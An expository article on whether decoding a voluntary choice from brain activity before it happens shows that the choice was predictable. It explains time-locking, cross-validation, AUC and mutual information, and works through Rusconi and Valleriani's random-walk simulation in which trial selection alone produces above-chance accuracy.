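# Does Decoding a Choice Before It Happens Show That It Was Predictable? Time-Locking, Trial Selection and Classifier Accuracy

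## What is claimed when a classifier decodes a choice before it happens?

Neuroscientists have long tried to find out when a decision forms before a voluntary action. In one common experiment, a person rests a finger of each hand on a button and presses left or right whenever they like, while a scanner or electrodes record their brain activity. Afterwards, the researchers cut out the seconds of the recording around each press and align these segments so that every press falls at time zero. For each moment before zero, they then train a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, to distinguish left-press segments from right-press segments. Guessing would be right half the time. If the classifier does better than that on activity from, say, five seconds before the press, the researchers have decoded the choice before the person acted on it.

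Researchers disagree about what it shows when a classifier decodes a choice from brain activity before it happens. Many have taken such results as evidence that the brain settles a choice before the person is aware of it, and people have used the results in arguments about free will and legal responsibility. Rusconi and Valleriani (2016), in *Predict or classify*, objected that aligning segments of the recording to the button press can itself raise the classifier's accuracy, so it may succeed on activity that holds no predictive information. The disagreement depends on details of the procedure and on what people mean by "predict".

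### How decoding works

Researchers call the pieces of recording epochs, and they call lining them up time-locking. *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses* (Grootswagers, Wardle and Carlson, 2016) demonstrates the whole procedure with an experiment in which 20 volunteers saw pictures of 48 objects, half of them animate (a parrot, a dog) and half not (a chair, a tree). Their brain activity was recorded with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields that the activity produces. Each epoch ran from 100 milliseconds before a picture appeared to 600 milliseconds after. Such data are stimulus-locked, meaning that the experimenter set the moment that serves as time zero. The classifier's accuracy stayed at 50 percent until about 80 milliseconds after the picture appeared, then rose.

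The flat stretch before zero also serves as a check for errors. The brain has no information about the picture before it appears, so accuracy above chance at that point means the analysis contains a mistake. When Grootswagers and colleagues deliberately tested a classifier on the same data they had trained it on, its accuracy was above chance even before the picture appeared.

Event-locked data provide no such check. Time zero is the participant's own press or decision, which researchers can place only after it has occurred. They want to study the period before it, and they hope to find above-chance accuracy there. Researchers also choose which event to use. In *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*, Bode, He and colleagues (2011) had people watch letters that changed every half second and report which one was on the screen when they became aware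 of their decision. Time zero in that study is the reported moment of deciding, and the press comes slightly later.

At each time point, the classifier receives one list of numbers per epoch, such as the voltage at every electrode, together with the epoch's label, left or right. Training finds the boundary that best separates the two groups of lists. With enough numbers per epoch, some boundary will separate almost anything, even noise, so the classifier has to be tested on epochs left out of training. In k-fold cross-validation, researchers split the epochs into k groups, train on all but one, test on the remaining group, and repeat until every group has served as the test set. The reported accuracy is the average over the rounds. Bode and colleagues trained on nine of ten scanning runs and tested on the remaining one, repeating this ten times. Rusconi and Valleriani held back one left and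 one right epoch at a time, so each round scored 0, 50 or 100 percent. *Vocal Emotion Perception and Musicality*, a study of scalp voltages (EEG), used a single held-back trial per round. Repeating this process at every time point gives a curve of accuracy against time, and the published claims are based on that curve.

Chance level is the accuracy a classifier would reach if the activity held no information about the label. For two equally frequent labels it is 50 percent, but only on average. Over 500 test epochs, pure guessing has a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points, so a score of 52 or 53 percent is little evidence that the activity held information about the label. With 500 epochs and two classes, the MEG study *Target of selective auditory attention can be robustly followed with MEG* put its empirical chance level at 53 or 55 percent, depending on the method. Researchers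 can also estimate chance level by shuffling the labels thousands of times and measuring the resulting accuracy. When labels are not equally frequent, a classifier can score well without using the activity. If 80 percent of presses are left presses, always answering "left" scores 80 percent. Calculating accuracy separately for each label and then averaging the results removes that advantage.

The AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a classifier separates two kinds of trial. Most classifiers give each trial a score, and the analyst picks a cut-off above which the score counts as "left". Lowering the cut-off catches more left trials but also mislabels more right ones. The curve plots the share of left trials correctly caught against the share of right trials wrongly caught at every cut-off. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly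 drawn left trial scores higher than a randomly drawn right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The AUC is also common in research on language models, where a small classifier called a probe is trained on a neural network's internal activations. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, recorded a model's activations at the end of each programming task, before the model had written anything, and predicted whether its code would be correct with an AUC of 0.881. Given one task that the model went on to solve and one that it went on to fail, the probe scores the solved task higher about 88 percent of the time.

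Accuracy above chance shows that something in the recording differs between the two kinds of epoch, but not what that difference is. In the picture experiment, the volunteers pressed one button for animate objects and another for inanimate ones. Grootswagers and colleagues swapped the buttons every block because otherwise the classifier might have picked up signals related to finger movements rather than to the pictures. The time at which accuracy first rises above chance is also uncertain. A strong signal reaches statistical significance earlier than a weak one that began at the same moment, and filtering can smear a signal backwards in time. In one of their simulations, a low-pass filter at 30 hertz made a signal detectable 40 milliseconds before it began.

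### Measuring information in bits

Accuracy depends on the classifier as well as on the data. Information theory supplies a measure that does not, and Rusconi and Valleriani built much of their argument on it. The starting point is entropy, the uncertainty in a variable X whose possible values x have probabilities p(x):

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x))

The unit is the bit. A person who presses left and right equally often, with no pattern, has an entropy of 1 bit per press; a person who always presses left has an entropy of 0. Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once another variable Y is known:

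H(X|Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂(1/p(x|y))

Mutual information is the difference between the two, the amount of uncertainty that knowing Y removes:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Timme and Lapish (2018), in *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience*, illustrate this with two linked coins. Each coin is fair on its own, but when they are tossed together, both land heads 40 percent of the time, both land tails 40 percent of the time, and each of the two mismatches occurs 10 percent of the time. The first coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Someone who has seen the second coin knows that the first matches it with probability 0.8, which leaves an uncertainty of 0.8 × log₂(1/0.8) + 0.2 × log₂(1/0.2), or about 0.722 bits. The mutual information is therefore 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits.

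The same numbers describe a classifier that is right 80 percent of the time, with the button a person presses as the first coin and the label the classifier assigns as the second. Such a classifier removes only a little more than a quarter of the uncertainty about which button is pressed. At 57 percent, the highest accuracy that Bode and colleagues reported, the same calculation gives about 0.014 bits if errors are split evenly between left and right. The brain activity may hold more information than the classifier extracts, since a classifier can lose information but cannot add any.

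The formula has no direction in it. The second coin gives as much information about the first as the first gives about the second, and the same holds when one variable comes earlier in time. Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, used mutual information to define predictive information, the information that a system's past provides about its future:

I(past; future) = average of log₂[P(future|past) / P(future)]

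The ratio is the probability of a given future after one has observed the past, divided by its probability beforehand. In a sequence of heads and tails where each toss repeats the previous one with probability 0.8, only the latest toss matters for what comes next, so the whole past gives 0.278 bits about the next toss, just as one linked coin did about the other. Bialek and colleagues show that, for a system whose statistics do not change over time, this information also equals the entropy of the past plus the entropy of the future minus their joint entropy. For two neighbouring tosses, that is 1 + 1 − 1.722 = 0.278. The formula is symmetric, so the future gives exactly as much information about the past, and "postdiction" is no easier than prediction when measured in bits.

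The word "average" matters most for decoding. The average runs over all pasts and all futures, each weighted by how often it occurs. In the button experiment, that includes the long stretches in which the person sits still and presses nothing. An analyst who computes mutual information over a selected set of epochs has computed a different quantity, even with the same formula. *Efficient representation as a design principle for neural coding and computation* (Bialek, de Ruyter van Steveninck and Tishby, 2007) explains why an animal should care about the unselected version. An animal always acts a little after it observes, so the only useful bits are those about what has not happened yet.

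### Sorting, forecasting and commitment

Some of the confusion about decoding comes from the word "predict." In machine learning, a classifier "predicts" the label of any example left out of its training, however old the example is. Grootswagers and colleagues use the word this way for a classifier that works out which picture a person was looking at during the recording. In ordinary speech, to predict a choice is to say what someone will choose before they choose it. Rusconi and Valleriani stress the difference, writing that "classifiers are not predictive models."

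Researchers have used the same accuracy curve to support three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that, among epochs that all ended in a press, a classifier can use activity from before the press to separate left presses from right ones better than chance. Cross-validated accuracy tests this directly, and if the analysis is sound, accuracy reliably above chance is enough to support the claim.

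A forecasting claim goes further, holding that someone watching the signal live, without knowing whether or when a press will come, could predict better than the base rate that one is coming, or which one. In *What Is the Readiness Potential?*, Schurger, Hu and colleagues (2021) set a standard of this kind for the readiness potential, a slow negative drift in the averaged scalp EEG before a self-initiated movement. They write that the surest evidence that it reflects a decision to move would be to find it on single trials before individual movements and at no other time. Few signals could meet so strict a standard, but a signal can still forecast movements less reliably. People in the experiment by Bode and colleagues pressed about once every 30 seconds. Suppose an alarm sounded in 80 percent of the seconds just before a press and in 20 percent of all other seconds. Over 3,000 seconds, with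 100 presses, it would give 80 correct alarms and 580 false ones. It would do much better than the base rate, even though about seven in eight of its alarms would be false.

The boldest claim is that the decision had already been made by the time the activity became decodable, and that the person would carry it out unless something intervened. Benjamin Libet, whose experiments in the 1980s started the debate, wrote that the brain "decides" to start the movement, or at least gets ready to start it, before the person is aware of deciding. Preparing for an act is different from being committed to it, but later writers have often dropped Libet's qualification. According to the review *Free Will and Neuroscience*, an unconscious process has already "decided" what to do while the subject still thinks the choice is open. Bode and colleagues, in a single abstract, describe decisions as "decoded",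 call the activity patterns "predictive" and write of the "unconscious generation" of decisions, although they caution that their data cannot show that the activity caused the choice.

A classifier can distinguish left presses from right ones without being able to predict whether a press is about to happen. If it was trained only on epochs that ended in a press, it has no label for "no press", so when run live it would label every idle second left or right. Similarly, suppose someone photographs a railway platform once a minute and keeps only the pictures of people who boarded a train within the next minute. Where those people stood will distinguish northbound from southbound passengers almost perfectly. But where people stand in a new picture will not show who is about to board, because some of them have come to meet a friend, and the pictures that were kept included no one like that.

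Being able to predict a choice also doesn't show that the person has already made it. If a colleague has ordered tea on nine days out of ten, we can predict from that habit, with about 90 percent confidence, that she will order tea tomorrow, even though she hasn't thought about it yet. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) argues similarly that, in language models, a probe's ability to read out an answer early is not by itself evidence that the model has settled on it.

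## How can a classifier succeed when the data were built to contain no prediction?

With real brain recordings, nobody knows beforehand whether the activity before a choice predicts it, so an accuracy curve alone cannot show where the accuracy came from. Rusconi and Valleriani therefore simulated a process in which nothing before an event shows which event will come, then analysed the data the way neuroscientists analyse button presses. The classifier still scored well above 50 percent.

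### The walker and the two buttons

The process is a random walk along a line between two walls. At each time step, a walker moves one position left or right with equal probability. Each wall has a button and a light. Whenever the walker reaches a wall, it presses the button and then walks on. This usually does nothing, because the buttons have power only at random moments, for one time step at a time, regardless of where the walker is. If the walker is pressing a button at such a moment, the light on that wall flashes. Each trial is the stretch of walking just before a flash, labelled "left" or "right" after the wall that lit up.

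In this model of voluntary action, the wall stands for what a person does, the arrival time for when they do it, and the power for whether they do it at all. Libet had reported that his participants sometimes felt an urge to move and then held back. Rusconi and Valleriani treat the power as this kind of veto, which stops most presses from having any effect. The left light can flash only when the walker is at the left wall, but most visits there end without a flash.

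The model works only because the power is rarely on. If the power were always on, the walker's position would predict the next flash very well. In a room with 12 positions, a walker one step from the left wall reaches that wall before the other one 10 times out of 11. Rusconi and Valleriani assume that the gaps between moments of power are much longer than the walker needs to wander over the whole room, so the walker could be anywhere by the time the power comes on.

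A trace of information remains, because a walker at the left wall could still be there if the power comes on at the next step, but this rarely happens. In a room with three positions and power in one step out of 1,000, someone who sees the walker at the left wall and bets that the next flash will be on the left wins 50.05 percent of the time. As the power becomes rarer, the figure approaches 50 percent.

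To make a left trial in their simulation, Rusconi and Valleriani generated a very long walk in which the walker visited every position many times. Instead of waiting for a flash, they picked one of the visits to the left wall at random and kept the steps leading up to it. To make a right trial, they generated a new walk and picked a visit to the right wall. Any walk that supplied a left trial also contained many visits to the right wall, so it could equally well have supplied a right trial. Using a new walk each time also kept one trial from influencing the next. Experimenters want the same independence between trials when they ask people not to press in a pattern.

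### What the classifier found

Rusconi and Valleriani aligned the trials so that the flash fell at time zero. At each time step they trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups with the straight boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. They chose it because the button-press studies had used it. A brain scan gives many numbers at each moment, but the walker has only its position, so the boundary is a single cut-off point.

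They tested the classifier on one held-back left-right pair of trials at a time. Each simulated participant had equal numbers of left and right trials, and the curves are averages over 500 participants, so a lucky set of trials cannot explain the result.

Rusconi and Valleriani tried two rooms, one with 5 positions between the walls (7 in all) and one with 10 (12 in all). In both, accuracy was 100 percent at the flash and declined going back in time, but was still above 50 percent many steps earlier. It declined faster in the smaller room. They point out that if they had not known how the data were made, they would have taken the curve as evidence of activity that predicts the upcoming choice.

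Cross-validation does not prevent this mistake. The classifier correctly sorted held-out trials, but those trials had been selected in the same way as the training trials, since all of them ended in a flash.

In a second version, the walker could jump from any position to any other in a single step, with equal probability, on a network known as a complete graph. Rusconi and Valleriani kept the walls and selected the trials exactly as before, but accuracy stayed at 50 percent throughout the period before the flash, whatever the size of the room. Time-locking therefore raises accuracy only when the state of the system depends on its state some time earlier.

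Rusconi and Valleriani describe their argument as a *reductio ad absurdum*. One process that a classifier can decode with high accuracy but without prediction is enough to show that accuracy does not imply prediction, though it does not show that any particular brain recording lacks predictive information. Their walker has no tendency to move toward either wall, whereas in accumulator models, which many neuroscientists use to describe decisions, activity drifts toward a threshold and so carries information about what is coming.

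A critic could also object that the brain has no signals that, like the walker's visits to the wall, are necessary for an event but not sufficient. Rusconi and Valleriani answer with an experiment in which people cancelled movements even after a computer had predicted them from brain signals in real time.

### A room with three positions

The effect is easiest to follow in the smallest room that has any space between the walls, with a left wall, a middle and a right wall. From the middle, the walker steps to either wall with probability 1/2. At a wall, it stays where it is or steps back to the middle, again with probability 1/2 each. Rusconi and Valleriani use the same rule at the walls of their longer rooms, so that the walker spends equal time at every position. The transition matrix lists these probabilities:

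| From | To left wall | To middle | To right wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left wall | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Middle | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Right wall | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The matrix shows where the walker goes next, but the classifier works on where it was before the flash. Bayes' rule turns one into the other. If π(i) is the share of time the walker spends at position i, and P(i→j) is the probability of stepping from i to j, then the probability that a walker now at j came from i is

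P(came from i | now at j) = π(i) P(i→j) / π(j)

Here every share is 1/3, so the shares cancel. The matrix is also symmetric, so a step from i to j is as likely as a step from j to i. The backward probabilities therefore equal the forward ones. For example, a walker now at the left wall was either there or in the middle one step ago, each with probability 1/2. Rusconi and Valleriani used this symmetry in time to generate their trials.

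We can therefore find where the walker was before a left flash by starting at the left wall and applying the matrix once for each step back. For right trials, we swap the left and right columns.

| Steps before a left flash | At left wall | In middle | At right wall | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 75% |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 62.5% |
| 3 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 56.25% |

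The best possible classifier answers "left" when the walker is at the left wall, answers "right" when it is at the right wall, and guesses when it is in the middle. One step before the flash, the walker is at the correct wall in half the trials, and the classifier gets all of those right. In the other half, the walker is in the middle, and the classifier guesses correctly half the time. Its accuracy is therefore 1/2 + 1/4, or 75 percent. Two steps before the flash, the walker is at the wrong wall in a quarter of trials, and accuracy falls to 62.5 percent.

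So if an analyst finds the walker at the left wall one step before the flash in one of these trials, the trial is certainly a left trial. Someone watching live who sees the walker there can predict the next flash with only 50.05 percent accuracy, if the power comes on in one step out of 1,000. The analyst does better because they also know that a flash comes at the next step. Rusconi and Valleriani make a similar comparison for a longer room in which the power is always on. When the walker is one step from the left wall, the left light will flash at the next step with probability 0.5, or with probability 1 for someone who knows that a flash comes next.

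Choosing trials by how they end also changes how the walk appears to move. Valleriani (2015), in *Circular analysis in complex stochastic systems*, imagined a drunkard who staggers at random between his home at position 0 and a bar at position 16, until he reaches one or the other. An observer keeps only the walks that end at the bar. In those walks, the drunkard at position 2 seems to step toward the bar three times out of four, although every step was a fair coin toss. The apparent probability of a step toward the bar is the true one multiplied by a ratio:

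apparent probability = 1/2 × h(i+1) / h(i)

The chance of ending at the bar from position i is h(i) = i/16. At position 2, the ratio h(3)/h(2) is 3/2, so the chance that the next step is toward the bar is 3/4 among the walks that end there. At position 1, the drunkard seems to step toward the bar every time, because the observer discarded any walk in which he stepped the other way and reached home. Valleriani notes that an observer who saw only the remaining walks would conclude that something was pulling the drunkard toward the bar, and nothing in the data would contradict that conclusion.

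The same thing happens to the time-locked walker. When Rusconi and Valleriani averaged its position over many trials, the average moved steadily toward the wall where the light was about to flash. In the three-position room, the average distance from the middle is 1/8 of the way to the wall three steps before the flash, then 1/4, then 1/2, and finally all the way. A curve like this looks like gradual preparation, even though each step of the original walk was random.

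### Why accuracy halves at each step

In the three-position room, the excess of accuracy over chance goes from 50 percentage points to 25, 12.5 and 6.25. The reason lies in the eigenvalues of the transition matrix. An eigenvector is a pattern that keeps its shape when the matrix acts on it and only changes in size, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which the size changes. This matrix has three:

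- (1, 1, 1), with eigenvalue 1
- (1, 0, −1), with eigenvalue 1/2
- (1, −2, 1), with eigenvalue −1/2

Any set of probabilities for the three positions is a mixture of these patterns. For a left trial, t steps before the flash, the mixture is

(1/3)(1, 1, 1) + (1/2)(1/2)ᵗ(1, 0, −1) + (1/6)(−1/2)ᵗ(1, −2, 1)

With t = 1 this gives (1/2, 1/2, 0), as in the table. For a right trial, the only change is that the term with (1, 0, −1) becomes negative. The other two patterns are the same seen from either wall, so they cannot help a classifier tell left from right. All the classifier has to go on is the (1, 0, −1) pattern, which halves with every step back. The best accuracy is therefore

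accuracy = 1/2 + (1/2)(1/2)ᵗ

In longer rooms more patterns differ between left and right trials, but most of them fade quickly. Far from the flash, the decline depends on the largest eigenvalue below 1, which Rusconi and Valleriani call λ₁. They use it to define the relaxation time, roughly how long the process takes to lose the memory of its present state:

τ = −1 / ln λ₁

Over one relaxation time, a pattern with eigenvalue λ₁ shrinks to about 37 percent of its size. Boyd, Diaconis and colleagues (2004), in *Fastest mixing Markov chain on a path*, give the eigenvalues of this same walk for a line of any length. With N positions, counting the walls, λ₁ is cos(π/N). That is 1/2 for three positions, about 0.90 for seven and about 0.97 for twelve. The difference between 0.90 and 0.97 may look small, but it triples the relaxation time. The table gives the best accuracy that any classifier could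 reach from the walker's position at a single moment, calculated from the matrix for each room:

| Steps before the flash | 3 positions | 7 positions | 12 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 56.3% | 93.8% | 100% |
| 10 | 50.0% | 71.5% | 93.5% |
| 20 | 50.0% | 57.6% | 81.1% |
| 50 | 50.0% | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Relaxation time (steps) | 1.4 | 9.6 | 28.8 |

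In the 12-position room, a classifier could be right every time from the walker's position five steps before the flash, because a walker that ends at the left wall cannot have been in the right half of the room five steps earlier. Twenty steps before the flash, it could still be right four times out of five. But the walker's position doesn't help predict which light will flash next in any of these rooms, as long as the power comes on rarely enough. The relaxation time, which is roughly how long the walker's position continues to depend on where it was earlier, grows with the square of the length in long rooms, so it is about four times as long in a room twice the length.

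### Slow systems look predictive earlier

Relaxation time depends on how often the walker moves as well as on the length of the room. Suppose the walker in the three-position room becomes sluggish, standing still nine times out of ten and otherwise moving as before. The eigenvalue rises from 0.5 to 0.95, and the relaxation time from 1.4 steps to 19.5. The best accuracy for the original walker is above 60 percent only in the last two steps before the flash, whereas for the sluggish walker it passes that level 31 steps before the flash. Neither walker makes a decision, but a researcher who took the first rise in accuracy as the moment of decision would conclude that the sluggish one decided much earlier.

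Boyd and colleagues proved that no walk has a shorter relaxation time, and so loses its memory faster, than the one Rusconi and Valleriani used, provided that it moves at most one position at a time and is as likely to step from one position to its neighbour as to step back. Rusconi and Valleriani therefore did not exaggerate the effect by choosing an unusually slow walk.

In a supplementary note, Rusconi and Valleriani added some links to the line with 10 positions between the walls, so that the walker could skip parts of it. Accuracy fell to chance sooner than on the plain line but later than when the walker could jump anywhere, in which case it fell immediately. The more connected the network, the shorter the period before the flash in which a classifier succeeds.

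How often researchers record the signal also affects accuracy. If they recorded the position of the original three-position walker only every tenth step, the best accuracy one sample before the flash would be 50.05 percent, and the walker would seem to jump around at random. Rusconi and Valleriani observe that a line can look like a much more connected network when the recording is slow compared with the process. An accuracy of 50 percent therefore doesn't prove that the process has no memory, because the memory may be shorter than the gap between samples.

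Rusconi and Valleriani suggest that relaxation times could explain some brain imaging results, because different brain regions have different intrinsic time scales. In the button-press studies, accuracy rose early in some regions, late in others and not at all in the rest, and some of the regions with high accuracy were also particularly large. Their model would produce the same pattern if large, slow, sparsely connected networks gave high accuracy and small, fast, highly connected ones gave little. They tested this only in simulations, so it remains a possible explanation rather than a finding about the brain. Still, when one region becomes decodable several seconds before another, the reason may be that its activity changes more slowly rather than that the decision started there.

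## What does mutual information show with and without knowledge of the event?

The classifier in the random-walk simulation scored well above chance, even though the walker's position doesn't help predict the next flash. To find out where the accuracy came from, Rusconi and Valleriani calculated the mutual information between the walker's position and the side of the flash. It is up to 1 bit if the observer knows when the flash happens, and zero if the observer doesn't.

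### Knowing when the flash comes

Let X be the walker's position at some moment and S the side of the flash, left or right. The time-locked mutual information is the information that X gives about S when the calculation includes only epochs that end in a flash:

I₀(X; S) = I(X; S | the flash is at time 0)

This condition changes where the walker is likely to be. At an arbitrary moment it is equally likely to be at any position, but at time zero it must be at one of the two walls, and shortly before then it is probably near the wall where the light flashes.

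In the three-position room, one step before a flash, the walker is either in the middle or at the wall where the light is about to flash, with probability 1/2 each. Someone who knows that a flash comes next, but not on which side, therefore gives the three positions probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, an uncertainty of 1.5 bits. Learning the side reduces this to 1 bit, so the position and the side share 0.5 bits. The same calculation for other moments gives:

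| Steps before the flash | Uncertainty about position | Uncertainty once the side is known | Time-locked information | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | 100% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 75% |
| 2 | 1.561 | 1.5 | 0.061 | 62.5% |
| 3 | 1.579 | 1.561 | 0.018 | 56.25% |

Timme and Lapish suggest thinking of bits as the average number of yes/no questions needed to find out the value of a variable. Here the question is "Was it the left light?" One step before the flash, the walker is at a wall in half the epochs, and we can answer the question from its position. In the other half it is in the middle, where knowing its position doesn't help. Knowing the position therefore saves half a question on average, or 0.5 bits.

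A classifier that reports only "left" or "right" conveys less information than this. If it is right 75 percent of the time and errs equally often on both sides, its answers carry about 0.19 bits. The rest is lost because the output doesn't show whether an answer was a guess made from the middle or a certain answer made from the wall.

Information also fades faster than accuracy. Each step back from the flash halves the amount by which accuracy exceeds chance. Once several steps back, each further step cuts the information to about a quarter, because the information depends on the square of a small difference in probabilities. An accuracy curve can therefore stay visibly above 50 percent when very little information remains. Rusconi and Valleriani found the same general pattern in their longer rooms, where the time-locked information was highest at the flash and faded more slowly in larger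 rooms.

The figures are the same after the flash as before it, because this walk looks the same run forwards or backwards. One step after a flash, the walker's position gives 0.5 bits about which light flashed. Researchers who study how an event affects later activity can use that information because they know that the event happened, and Rusconi and Valleriani exempt such studies from their criticism. Classification therefore differs from prediction in which moments go into the average, not in the direction of time.

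### Not knowing when it comes

The unconditioned mutual information, which Rusconi and Valleriani call unconstrained, uses the walker's position at an arbitrary moment, with no knowledge of what follows. S is now the side of a flash that will come at some unspecified time:

I(X; S) = H(S) − H(S|X)

Left and right flashes are equally common, so H(S) is 1 bit. The power comes on so rarely that the walker could be anywhere by the time it does, so the flash is equally likely to be on either side whatever the walker's current position. Knowing that position therefore leaves the uncertainty at 1 bit, and the mutual information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

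Rusconi and Valleriani built their model so that position and side would be independent, which is why the mutual information is zero. They conclude that only the unconditioned measure accurately represents how they generated the trials.

The mutual information is exactly zero only in the limit as the fraction of steps with the power on approaches zero. If the power is on in 1 percent of steps in the three-position room, the position gives about 0.00005 bits about the side of the next flash, whenever it comes. If the power is always on, the position gives about 0.13 bits on average.

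Knowing the time makes a difference even when the power is always on. Rusconi and Valleriani give the example of a walker one step from the left wall, where knowing the time raises the probability that the left light flashes next from 0.5 to 1. The example needs a room with more than three positions, because in a three-position room a walker one step from the left wall is also one step from the right wall.

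The signal in this example still carries predictive information. In a room with seven positions and the power always on, the left light flashes in one step out of seven. A live observer who gives a flash a probability of 0.5 is forecasting far better than the base rate.

A better comparison keeps the walker where it is and turns the power down to 1 percent of steps. The live probability that the left light flashes next falls from 0.5 to 0.005. For someone who knows that a flash comes next, it is still 1. The correction that Valleriani applied to the drunkard's walk explains why. Among the walks that end in a flash at the next step, the apparent probability of a step to the wall is

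1/2 × (chance of a flash on reaching the wall) / (chance of a flash from here) = 1/2 × 0.01 / 0.005 = 1

The power appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. Time-locked data therefore look the same whether every visit to the wall produces a flash or only one in a hundred does.

### How the two measures are related

Someone watching live would want to know whether a light will flash a given number of steps from now and, if so, which one. The time-locked measure assumes that the flash happens, while the unconditioned measure does not specify when. A standard rule of information theory connects the time-locked measure to the live observer's question. The result below comes from applying that rule to this model, and Rusconi and Valleriani did not publish it.

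Let W be 1 if a light flashes exactly k steps ahead and 0 if none does. Let S be the side of that flash, or "none" if there isn't one. The chain rule of mutual information, which *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (2024) states and proves, splits what X tells about both into two parts:

I(X; W,S) = I(X; W) + I(X; S | W)

The rule holds because we can learn about the outcome in stages. The position gives some information about whether a flash is coming and, once we know that, some more about its side. The probabilities of the stages multiply, so their logarithms, and hence the bits, add.

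The last term is an average over the two values of W, each weighted by its probability. When W is 0, S is always "none", so there is nothing left to learn about it. Only the case with a flash remains:

I(X; W,S) = I(X; W) + P(W=1) · I(X; S | W=1)

The final factor is the time-locked information k steps before a flash. For a live observer, it is multiplied by P(W=1), the base rate of flashes. Time-locking sets this probability to 1 because the analyst discards every moment not followed by a flash. It also removes I(X; W), because every remaining epoch ends in a flash, so there is no uncertainty about whether one is coming.

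### What remains when flashes are rare

Suppose the power is on in 1 percent of steps in the three-position room, and the observer forecasts the next step (k = 1). The walker is at a wall two-thirds of the time, so P(W=1) is 2/3 × 0.01, or about 0.0067. The time-locked information therefore falls from 0.5 bits to about 0.0033 bits.

The position also gives a little information about whether a light will flash. From the middle, the walker always reaches a wall at the next step, so the chance of a flash is 1 percent. From either wall, the walker stays there only half the time, so the chance is 0.5 percent. A flash is therefore most likely from the middle, where it is also hardest to predict which light will flash. The difference in the chance of a flash makes I(X; W) about 0.0006 bits, bringing the total to about 0.0039 bits per step.

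Suppose an alarm signals "left next" whenever the walker is at the left wall. Over 30,000 steps, it sounds about 10,000 times, and the left light flashes at the next step about 50 times. The alarm is right 0.5 percent of the time, which is better than the 0.33 percent base rate for left flashes, but about 9,950 alarms are false. An analyst who aligns the epochs to the flashes sees only the 50 cases in which the alarm was right.

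The next table compares three rooms that differ only in how often the power is on. All figures are for one step ahead, in bits:

| Power on | Time-locked information | Live information about the side | Live information about whether a flash comes | Live total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.252 | 0.585 |
| 1 step in 100 | 0.5 | 0.0033 | 0.0006 | 0.0039 |
| 1 step in 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.00033 | 0.00006 | 0.00039 |

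A classifier would have the same accuracy curve in all three rooms, but a live observer gets 1,500 times as much information in the first room as in the last. Improving the classifier could not reveal this difference, because the epochs contain no record of how often the walker reached a wall without a flash.

When the power is always on, the lights show where the walker is, so forecasting the lights is the same as forecasting the walker. In any of these rooms, the walker's position gives the same 0.585 bits of information about its next position as in the first row. The walk is therefore partly predictable, and has predictive information in the sense used by Bialek and colleagues. But nobody can predict the power, and the lights can't flash without it.

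The same calculation applies to the button-press experiments. At the best accuracy Bode and colleagues reported, the classifier's answers carried about 0.014 bits per press about which side was pressed. People pressed about once every 30 seconds, so without knowing when a press would come, the information about the side of a press in one particular second some way ahead would be about 0.014/30, or 0.0005 bits. This figure excludes any information the brain activity might carry about whether a press was coming.

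### Bits per moment and bits per event

A forecast that supplies few bits per moment is not always poor. When events are rare, there is little uncertainty to remove, because "nothing will happen" is nearly always right. With the power on in 1 percent of steps, the uncertainty about what the lights will do at the next step is about 0.064 bits. The walker's position removes about 6 percent of that, compared with 50 percent in the time-locked data. The imaginary alarm for button presses, which sounded in 80 percent of the seconds just before a press and in 20 percent of the others, would supply about 0.04 bits per second out of a possible 0.21.

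Information can also be measured per event. Brenner, Strong and colleagues did this in *Symbols and synergy in a neural code* for a blowfly's motion-sensitive visual neuron. They treated each short slice of time as a yes/no variable (the neuron fires or it doesn't), calculated how much information this gives about the moving scene, and divided by the probability of firing. Each occurrence of an event carries more information the more the event's rate varies with what the fly sees, and none if the event is equally likely at all times.

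The neuron fired about 37 times a second, and each spike carried about 1.53 bits. That averages only about 0.06 bits per millisecond, because most milliseconds contain no spike. The low average doesn't mean that the spikes have little to do with the scene.

Dividing the walker's live information by the rate of flashes in the same way gives about 0.59 bits per flash, and this figure hardly changes as the power becomes rarer. It is slightly higher than the time-locked 0.5 bits because it includes the information about whether a flash is coming. So the position one step earlier is related to the flash, and a defender of time-locked decoding could fairly say that bits per moment understate this relationship.

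But the figure per flash doesn't make the alarm more useful to someone who has to act on it, because a live observer doesn't know which moments come before a flash and has to make a forecast at all of them. Calculating the figure also requires comparing every position with the average rate, which time-locked epochs can't supply because it depends on the moments without a flash.

### Where the zero holds

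The zero that Rusconi and Valleriani report holds for the side of a distant flash at an unspecified time. For a flash a fixed, small number of steps ahead, the calculation gives a small but nonzero value, because a walker at the left wall cannot set off the right light at the next step, however rare the power is. With the power on in 1 percent of steps, the live information falls from 0.0039 bits at one step ahead to about 0.0006 at two steps and 0.00016 at three.

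The unconditioned measure misses this partly because its S has only two values, left and right. S records only which side the eventual flash will be on, so the measure leaves out information about whether a flash is near. In the 12-position room, a walker in the middle is at least five steps from either wall. Someone who sees it there can be certain that neither light will flash in the next four steps, but this forecast adds nothing to the unconditioned measure.

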